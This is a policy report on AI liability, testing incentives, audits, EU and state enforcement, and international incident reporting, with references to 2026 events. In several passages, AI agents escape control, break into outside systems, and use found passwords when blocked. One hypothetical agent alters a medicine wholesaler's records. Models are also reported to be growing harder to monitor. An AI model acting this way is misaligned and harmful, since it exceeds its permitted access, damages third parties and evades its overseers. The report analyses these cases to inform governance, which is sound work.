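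### When federal law displaces a state claim

Warning claims mostly arise under state law, which gives way if it conflicts with federal law, a rule called pre-emption. A federal agency's approval of a warning defeats some state claims but not others.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company was held liable for an inadequate warning even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its label. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after a physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and some entered an artery. The label warned of gangrene but did not specifically warn about this method of injection. Using a drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider the company's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warning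 adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

The Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to three. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for approval, and no evidence showed that the FDA would have rejected the change. The trial court had found evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026. John Durnell alleged that about 20 years of using the weedkiller Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's main ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer. It had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not add one without the EPA's permission.

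Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held, seven to two, that Durnell's claim would impose such a requirement and was therefore pre-empted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that this left Durnell without a remedy, according to KIOS's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). Experts expected a ruling for Monsanto to narrow its liability in tens of thousands of other cases.

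An AI developer's position is currently much more like Wyeth's. No federal agency appears to approve the warnings for frontier models, and a developer can change its notice to users whenever it likes. The voluntary tests run by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, do not change this. An official statement that state lawsuits interfere with federal policy would probably not block those lawsuits either. In *Wyeth*, the Court refused to defer to such a statement by the FDA, which had reversed its longstanding position without giving the public a chance to comment.

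Congress could change this by passing an AI law that includes a federal approval process and a pre-emption clause. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, suggests that courts may rule similarly under other laws with both features.

The effect on liability would depend on the clause's wording. The pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging, while the medical device clause covers any requirement related to safety or effectiveness. If a federal agency had approved both the household assistant and its warnings, a clause like the one for pesticides would bar the family's warning claim, but the family could still argue that the assistant should have blocked unapproved passwords. It could lose both claims under a clause like the one for medical devices.

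The effect on liability would also depend on what the agency reviewed. In *Durnell*, the Court distinguished an earlier case in which claims about a pesticide's effectiveness had survived because the EPA had not reviewed effectiveness when it approved the label. By the same reasoning, if an agency tested models only for help with biological weapons, its review should not displace a claim over emotional dependence.

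A single federal warning would spare developers from satisfying juries in 50 states, but it could quickly go out of date. When Durnell raised this concern about pesticides, the Court answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm to the EPA or face penalties, and that the EPA can require a new label. An AI law that displaced state claims without imposing similar duties could leave users with an outdated warning and no way to sue over it.

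### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that tests more finds more dangers and may then have to warn about more of them. If it doesn't, its test reports can become the claimants' best evidence.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a fault that will cause $50 million of harm. A test costs $1 million and always finds the fault, and fixing it costs $10 million and prevents all the harm. Testing and fixing costs $4 million on average, while the expected harm without a test is $15 million. The developer should clearly run the test, but its own costs depend on the liability rule:

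| When the developer must pay | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Only for dangers it knew about | $0 | $4 million |
| For dangers it should have known about, with victims recovering all their losses | $15 million | $4 million |
| For dangers it should have known about, with victims recovering a fifth of their losses | $3 million | $4 million |
| For all harm, whatever anyone could have known, with victims recovering all their losses | $15 million | $4 million |

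American law generally follows the "should have known" rule, so deliberate ignorance is no defence. In this example, though, testing saves the developer money only if victims can expect to recover more than about 27% of their losses. Many victims may never learn that a model caused their injury.

The incentive not to look for faults is worst for a new kind of fault that no expert would have checked for. A court would not blame a developer for missing it, but could blame one that found it and gave no warning.

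The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell identified the same problem in a 2012 theoretical model. If companies pay for harm only when they are negligent, requiring them to disclose everything they learn gives them a reason to learn less. Under strict liability, a disclosure requirement doesn't change how much they learn, because they pay for the harm anyway.

Developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding a scandal or a failed product. OpenAI published unflattering results about Astra while facing dozens of lawsuits, so the threat of liability evidently does not stop all testing. The rules of evidence also give developers a little protection. In federal court, a claimant cannot use a warning added after an injury to prove that the product had needed one. But this rule would not cover the developer's earlier record of the 20 break-ins.

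### Compulsory testing

The most direct remedy is to require the tests. Pesticide manufacturers must submit safety data before they can sell a product. A similar rule for AI would work best for hazards with an agreed test, such as the password habit. It would do less for unknown hazards, because a company might run only the required tests.

AISI's simulation exposed behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed, which is some evidence that additional testing finds more dangers. But AISI's testing was voluntary, so this example does not show that compulsory testing leads to better warnings.

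In their study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. They see laws like SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Their argument is a good reason to try compulsory testing, but it doesn't show that such testing works.

### Liability for what developers should have known

Liability does not require a new agency, and it can cover a household accident that no regulator thought to test for. It fails when victims cannot identify the cause of their injury or when the developer cannot pay.

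*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a stronger version for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, even if it was not at fault, and would have to carry insurance. Staying ignorant would no longer protect it from liability, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its work. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care.

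The evidence for this approach is theory and a comparison with nuclear power. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations. After one utility ignored warnings, the industry's own inspection body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the removal of two senior executives. The regulator's involvement makes it hard to know how much of the industry's safety record to credit to liability and insurance. Nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes AI developers test more. Trout's proposal would not cover the household accident, which was far too small.

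### Limited protection for incident reports

Pilots in the United States who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and does not stop injured passengers from suing. NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people report mistakes when it is safe to. It is much harder to show how many crashes the reports prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same period.

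A similar offer might attract fewer AI developers, since a developer facing large damages claims may care little about avoiding a fine. Texas has tried something close to it. The state's AI governance act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence against state penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing. The act does not protect the company from an injured person's lawsuit, and its effect on testing appears to be unknown.

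A 2005 federal law on patient safety suggests a better way to decide which safety records claimants can use in court. Claimants generally cannot use the reports that hospitals send to special safety organisations, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. Under a similar rule for the household assistant, the developer's report to an authority would stay out of court, but the family could still demand the original test results and the assistant's logs. The developer should still have to warn the deployer, because otherwise it could tell an official about the password habit and leave the family uninformed. With that condition, the protection would be most valuable for new kinds of fault, which required tests do not cover and which courts would not blame a developer for missing.

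## How international standards could be enforced

Suppose several countries adopt a compulsory limit of one break-in per 1,000 blocked tasks, and the developer of the bookkeeping model releases it even though it exceeds the limit. Enforcing the limit takes three steps. Somebody has to detect that the model breaks in too often, somebody with authority has to decide that this violates the rule, and the developer has to face consequences. A private lawsuit can do all of this, but only after the model has harmed someone who can prove that it caused the harm. The other methods differ mainly in who takes each step.

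| Method | Who detects the breach? | Who decides? | What does it cost the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | The company, researchers or journalists | Usually the company | Reputation |
| Independent audit | The auditor | A regulator or customer who reads the audit | Whatever the law or contract provides |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators | The company, unless a law gives someone else the decision | Embarrassment, if the evaluators may publish |
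| Condition on market access | Testers and auditors | The importing country's regulator | Lost sales |
| Treaty inspection | International inspectors | A group of states | Sanctions, if the states agree on them |

### What the EU can do and what it has done

The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers today. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly.

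So far, the Commission has only requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date of the first requests as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. The Commission asked leading developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all of them had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

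On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there were, which models caused them, which ones affected Europe and what the companies have changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No formal investigation or fine appears to have followed by early December.

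Even the European Commission, the regulator with the most legal power, has trouble detecting incidents. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

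Outsiders can help enforce the rules, but some have no way to report a violation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge of a developer, including contractors, and a separate channel for companies that build products on its model. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. In the bookkeeping example, an engineer at the developer could report the break-ins anonymously and the Irish software firm could file a complaint, but the supplier in Singapore could do neither.

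Even with good evidence, the Commission might fail to establish a breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the agents' attacks. Some of the agents ran on models that nobody had put on the EU market.

The Commission would also have to expect a political backlash from Washington if it imposed a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face heavy consequences, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

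Campaigners want the Commission to accept that risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months have now passed. In a November letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

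A corrective order may be a more useful penalty than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more. For the bookkeeping model, such an order would also protect people sooner, because the break-ins would stop while the developer fixed the fault.

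### State fines and Illinois's audits

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks SB 53, for example by failing to report an incident or follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These caps are tiny compared with the EU's. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion:

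| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual turnover | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |

California would have to penalize 1,200 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine. How courts count violations could therefore matter more than the cap on each penalty. If a developer promises in its framework to investigate every intrusion and then ignores 20, the attorney general might count 20 violations, while the developer would argue that there was only one, a faulty procedure.

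California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 yet. State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI did anything wrong in the attorney general's November suit over its agents. New York cannot enforce its law until January 2027. The state penalties are still worth having because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and explain itself in public, which may worry it more than losing $1 million.

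Illinois goes further than California on detection because it will require independent audits from 2028. Auditors can find what a company missed or chose not to report, while California officials rely mostly on what the company tells them.

How much an audit finds depends on what the auditor may see. Suppose a developer's AI agents produced 100,000 activity logs last year, and ten of them record a break-in. An auditor who reads 1,000 logs chosen at random has just under a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. An auditor who can search all the logs for unusual logins might find most of them in an afternoon. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its written procedures might find none.

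Timing is another weakness. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months, so a yearly audit could describe models that most customers no longer use. A sensible remedy would be to audit the developer's procedures once a year and test each important new model separately. The auditor should also have to report serious findings to the regulator. Otherwise, a company that pays for the audit could read about the password habit and release the model anyway.

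### Promises that a company can withdraw

The internal monitoring and outside assessors promised in the White House accord of September 2026 may improve detection. But each company's own directors decide whether it has broken its promise, and the accord provides no penalty if they are too lenient.

Anthropic's experience shows how a voluntary commitment can weaken under competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that unconditional promise from the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense for Anthropic, because a pause by one careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. But companies are also most tempted to skip safety work when competition is close,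 which is when outsiders most need such a promise.

California's SB 53 would not normally prevent such a change, because a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publication gives outsiders notice. A company that instead quietly ignored its old promise would risk a penalty and a claim that it had deceived consumers.

There is evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. OpenAI paused training runs in 2026 and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without a regulator's order. However, it did so after its agents had attacked outsiders and while politicians and the press were watching closely. It would be risky to assume that a company would do the same about a fault nobody else had noticed.

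### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems can examine models that it uses only internally, which a condition on sales would not cover. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring in three weeks.

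However, a company can limit the access it grants. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had handled the problem. An embedded evaluator could face similar restrictions, and might also hesitate to criticise people she works with every day or a company that can end the arrangement.

Independent evaluators would be more like inspectors if the law let them see internal models and logs, let them report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's permission, and barred the company from removing them for doing so. A public body should also choose or at least approve them. Hungary has proposed making independent evaluators compulsory in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, and Amodei has since asked Congress for a similar requirement in the United States. If both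 the EU and the United States adopted such a requirement, a company could no longer gain time over its American rivals by removing its evaluators.

### When it pays to comply

Suppose the developer with the $40 billion turnover faces a cost of $200 million to fix the password habit, retest the model and delay its release. If it breaks the rule instead, it saves that money but risks a penalty. The table compares the two choices, leaving aside damages and harm to the developer's reputation.

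| Penalty | Expected cost of breaking the rule if the chance of the penalty is 10% | If the chance is 50% | Complying is cheaper if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 million state fine | $100,000 | $500,000 | Never |
| A $1.2 billion EU fine | $120 million | $600 million | 17% |
| Exclusion from a market that earns it $4 billion in profit | $400 million | $2 billion | 5% |

The EU's maximum fine is large, but a developer pays it only if every step of enforcement succeeds. If the Commission has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, a 50% chance of then proving it, and a 50% chance of then being willing to impose the full fine, the overall chance is 12.5%, and a developer that cared only about money might still break the rule.

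Raising any one of those three chances to 70% would bring the total to 17.5%, just enough to make complying the cheaper choice. Inspectors who reliably find breaches may therefore achieve as much as a larger fine. An order to withdraw the model until it passes the test would also help, because the developer would lose most of the money and time it had hoped to save.

### Conditions on market access

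Excluding a developer from a large market is the most powerful penalty in the table, and countries can do it without the consent of the developer's government. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members use it together. Under their plan, which PYMNTS summarises, a developer could sell in these countries' combined markets only if it tested its models before release and passed an independent audit. The countries would also pool money for safety research and set up common systems for monitoring incidents.

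Countries would have more leverage over a developer if they acted together. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales would risk $10 billion a year by ignoring a group of countries that made up a quarter of its sales, but only $400 million by ignoring a country that made up 1%. A group could also pay for one good testing laboratory instead of a dozen poor ones.

If the developer could not build a separate model for the group, it would have to make the same improvements for everyone. Some safety advocates count on this effect, but Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that pursuing leverage over American and Chinese developers is unrealistic. He thinks safety advocates should instead work on making the use of AI go well inside middle powers, a problem he considers neglected and easier to solve.

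The threat must also be credible. If these countries carried it out, their companies and hospitals would lose a tool they rely on, and only a handful of developers could replace it. A Brookings article on how middle powers can keep their freedom of choice in AI argues that none of them can match the United States or China across the whole AI industry, and that a joint effort is crucial but "should remain modest". Even so, the threat only has to be slightly credible to work. In the example above, a 6% chance of losing the market would make the developer comply.

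A more serious gap is that a sales ban doesn't cover models a company uses only internally, such as some of those behind the 2026 break-ins. The group could also make market access depend on how a developer controls its internal models, but checking this would require auditors inside the company. Models with published weights are another gap, since anyone can copy them across a border.

### What nuclear, aviation and ozone agreements can teach

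Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors count and weigh material, take samples and install cameras. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

North Korea's nuclear programme shows that inspections can detect a violation without stopping it. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's plutonium did not match its declarations. The agency's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993, but other states did not impose penalties severe enough to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

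The comparison between AI and nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in two ways. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an AI model is a file that people can copy, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. The treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the full inspections that other members accept. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would not cover most frontier developers.

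Rival governments have inspected each other before. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites from 1988 to 2001 under a treaty banning a class of missiles. Each government could see that the other was destroying its missiles, which gave it a reason to keep destroying its own.

To put the same reasoning in numbers, suppose a government values mutual compliance with an AI treaty at 3 points, a race without rules at 1, cheating while its rival complies at 4, and complying while its rival cheats at 0. Without inspections, it does better by cheating whatever its rival does. Now suppose inspectors may catch the cheating early enough for the rival to abandon the treaty, leaving both in a race. Complying becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught that early exceeds one in three, so inspectors could deter cheating without being certain to detect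 it.

The two great powers may not trust each other's inspectors. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can then gain influence, because authority shifts to whoever controls the audits and certificates. Auditing and certifying is a more promising role for these countries than threatening the great powers, provided that both great powers invite them to do it.

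Aviation offers a model that depends less on sanctions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines. It cannot fine anyone, but other governments act on its findings. After ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from adding American routes. An AI body could similarly publish audits of national regulators and let each country decide whose models to admit.

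But an aeroplane has to land at an airport the other country controls, whereas a model's answers arrive over the internet. Travellers can also choose another airline, while a country that rejects a frontier model has few substitutes. There would also be little to audit at first, because most countries have no frontier AI regulator.

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to LaForge and Orr's proposal. Its members agreed to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a strong reason to join, and every UN member eventually did. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chemical. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

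Unlike emissions into the atmosphere, an AI developer's private tests leave no trace that foreign scientists can measure. The trade ban also worked because the largest producers, including the United States, were parties to the treaty. A middle-power agreement would begin without the largest producers of frontier models.

### What Washington, Beijing and Brussels would accept

The United States still opposes a global regulatory scheme, but it has become more willing to deal with China directly. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House said that a further "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two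 sides to share practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain, when they would apply or how they would be enforced, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

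This is a change for Trump, who publicly rejected guardrails in September. But neither government has said it would accept inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Even the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September needs some domestic enforcement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental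 attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

The EU's digital ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. France's minister rejected the idea that safety is a matter only for the regions that build the models, Newsbomb reports. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

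According to Uuk, European officials hope a deal will be easier now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections. The Democratic majorities could help pass domestic laws on audits and evaluators, although Trump can veto them. They help much less with a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it.

Given these stated positions, treaty inspections of American and Chinese laboratories look unlikely in the next few years, but an incident channel is much more likely. The EU can already investigate developers and restrict their models without waiting for either government, so its response to the incidents of 2026 will be an early test of whether a market outside the United States and China can make frontier developers follow its rules.

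## How rules in different jurisdictions could be made compatible

A developer that sells one model worldwide has to follow laws that differ even on whether the model is covered. Governments can reduce these differences without all passing the same law, but some methods leave them less freedom than others do.

### Four degrees of compatibility

Identical rules leave countries the least discretion. For the bookkeeping model, every country would adopt the same limit on break-ins, with the same definitions and exceptions, and none could change them alone. EU regulations work like this, but EU members share a court that settles what the regulations mean. Without a shared court, judges in different countries may interpret the same text differently.

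Countries with equivalent rules each write their own law and accept compliance with a foreign law that protects people equally well. Ireland's law might limit break-ins, for example, while Singapore's might require software that blocks unapproved passwords. The hard part is deciding which laws are equivalent. The European Commission makes such decisions about foreign privacy laws, and the EU's highest court overturned two of its decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

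Mutual recognition of tests leaves each country's rules and limits in place. A laboratory in Singapore would run the test that Irish law requires, and Ireland would accept the result. The EU and the United States signed an agreement of this kind in 1998. It works for telecommunications equipment, but the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never became fully operational. Regulators evidently find it hard to trust each other's testers even for familiar products.

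Of the ways to make rules compatible, a shared reporting format leaves countries the most discretion. Countries agree on the questions in an incident report but decide for themselves which incidents must be reported and how quickly. The OECD published such a format in February 2025, with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory.

### Who is covered and for which risks

The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services, South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) and Japan's 2025 AI promotion law.

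| | Who is covered | What counts as a serious risk | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates the model | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Technical documentation and serious incidents to officials; a public summary of the training data |
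| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | A public framework and transparency report; confidential incident reports |
| New York | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of who owns the developer |
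| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size | Includes threats to state power, discrimination and violations of personal rights | A security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion |
| South Korea | Operators of models from 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions; separate duties for uses such as hiring and health care | Serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Risk assessments to the science ministry; notice to users that they are dealing with AI |
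| Japan | Anyone who develops or uses AI in business | No fixed definition | No fixed report; companies should cooperate with government inquiries, without penalties |

The training compute thresholds are the easiest part of the rules to compare. A data centre that took almost 12 days to pass California's threshold would pass the EU's in about 28 hours. The developer of a model trained there for a week would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in California.

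Retraining makes even this comparison uncertain. A firm might download a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and retrain it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above New York's threshold, and the New York State Legislature's text counts the original training together with later changes. But the text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used" that much computing power, and this firm used less than a fifth of the total, so a court could decide either way. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, so this one would not.

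The definitions of risk differ much more. A model that wrongly rejected a million job applicants could pose a systemic risk in the EU because it threatened fundamental rights on a large scale, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk in California or New York because it would not kill or injure anyone or damage property. New York also excludes dangers from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, an exception the EU's definition lacks. However, the American laws cover dangerous models that a Californian company uses only internally, and the EU's law may not.

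China's rules are the hardest to make compatible with those of other countries. A Chinese technical document from February 2024, since turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A British laboratory could run that test accurately, but Britain is unlikely to want to require models to pass it.

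The laws also differ in scope. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in the state, so it may apply to companies elsewhere. New York's law requires a connection with New York and exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

Disclosure rules are more compatible. New York followed California in letting developers include their transparency reports in a system card, so a developer can publish one document for both states and send a fuller version to EU regulators.

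### One incident and six jurisdictions

In a hypothetical case, a freight company is using a Californian developer's model on Monday 1 March 2027 when a customs website locks the model out. The model finds a password in a shared folder, enters a medicine wholesaler's network and alters delivery records. The wholesaler has warehouses in Dublin, New York, Seoul, Tokyo and Shanghai, and customers in Europe and the United States use the model.

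The wholesaler notices the altered records on 2 March but does not know that an AI was involved. That night, a patient in Dublin misses a dose and goes into intensive care. At noon on 3 March, the wholesaler traces the login to the freight company. The freight company alerts the developer, and an engineer finds matching logs. The developer's safety team confirms the model's role on 5 March.

| Authority | Who reports? | Does the event qualify? | When is the report due? |
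|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developer | Yes, for the injury; arguably also as a cybersecurity breach | 8–10 March for the breach, 18–20 March for the injury |
| California's emergency office | Developer | Yes, if a "loss of control" caused the injury | 18–20 March |
| New York's new AI office | Developer | Same question as in California | Noon on 6 March |
| South Korea's internet security agency | Wholesaler, if it provides an online service | Yes, as a computer intrusion | 3 March |
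| Shanghai's internet regulator | Wholesaler | Only if the damage passes a set level | Within hours on 2 March |
| Japan's privacy commission | Wholesaler | Only for certain leaks of personal data | About 5–7 March |

The European and Californian dates depend on whether the developer knew enough on 3 March or only on 5 March. The American answers also depend on what "loss of control" means, which neither state defines. The developer could argue that the freight company was able to stop the model at any time.

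The Asian reports come first but probably contain the least about the model, because the wholesaler writes them. An official in Seoul who reads about a stolen password and one in Brussels who reads about an AI model may not realise that both reports describe the same event. Even within the United States, California takes its confidential reports through a cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows, while New York's go to its financial regulator.

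Under both states' laws, danger to other patients would trigger the 24-hour report to an appropriate authority. New York's text mentions agencies "with jurisdiction" but does not require them to be American, so the right authority for a Dublin hospital could be an Irish one. A court might read this more narrowly, but the reporting requirement is the closest either law comes to requiring a warning abroad.

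### A common report

A single form could serve all six jurisdictions if it separated what any government may see from what only some may see:

| Field | Can governments share it? |
|---|---|
| Common incident number, with dates of the event and its discovery | Yes |
| Countries affected and type of harm | Yes |
| What the model did, in a few sentences | Yes |
| What others should do now | Yes, immediately |
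| Model and version | Usually, but the details of an unreleased model may be a trade secret |
| Whether the developer was using the model internally | Yes, but details of its internal risk assessments are restricted |
| Names of victims and users | Restricted by privacy law |
| Conversations and activity logs | Restricted by privacy law and trade secrets |
| Instructions, safeguards and suspected cause | Partly restricted by trade secrets |
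| Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Restricted for security; only those who can fix them |

The unrestricted fields would cover most of the information in California's and New York's short forms. Each authority would then add a line explaining why its own law applies.

Many laws restrict what can be shared. EU privacy law limits transfers of personal data abroad. California allows only staff with "a specific need to know" to see reports about internal use, according to Counsel Stack. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so the wholesaler's Shanghai logs might stay there. New York's law makes sharing easier, because a report remains exempt from the state's public records law after the office passes it to another government body.

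These laws mostly protect names, logs and technical details. They would rarely stop an official from telling colleagues abroad that version 4 of a model uses stray passwords when a website locks it out, which is what another hospital supplier needs to know. The common number would also let officials in Seoul and Brussels connect their reports without exchanging the restricted parts.

### What joint testing has shown

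Governments could share tests that find failures before they happen, as well as reports that describe them afterwards. The international network of AI safety institutes has practised this. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

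Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, in which the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers also varied in how well they matched human reviewers. Kenya would therefore learn little about how a model behaves in Kiswahili from a certificate based on English prompts.

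A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Participants from nine members tested for data leaks, fraud and hacking ability, but concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, which was sensible at such an early stage. The exercises are therefore good evidence that institutes can work together, but weak evidence that two of them working separately would reach the same result.

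Mutual recognition would first require a law that a foreign test could show compliance with. Among the six jurisdictions, only China has a numerical pass mark for a chatbot's answers, and the other countries would not want to adopt it. Mutual recognition would also require a way to choose competent laboratories. For this, other industries use ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories, and accreditation bodies that check one another's work.

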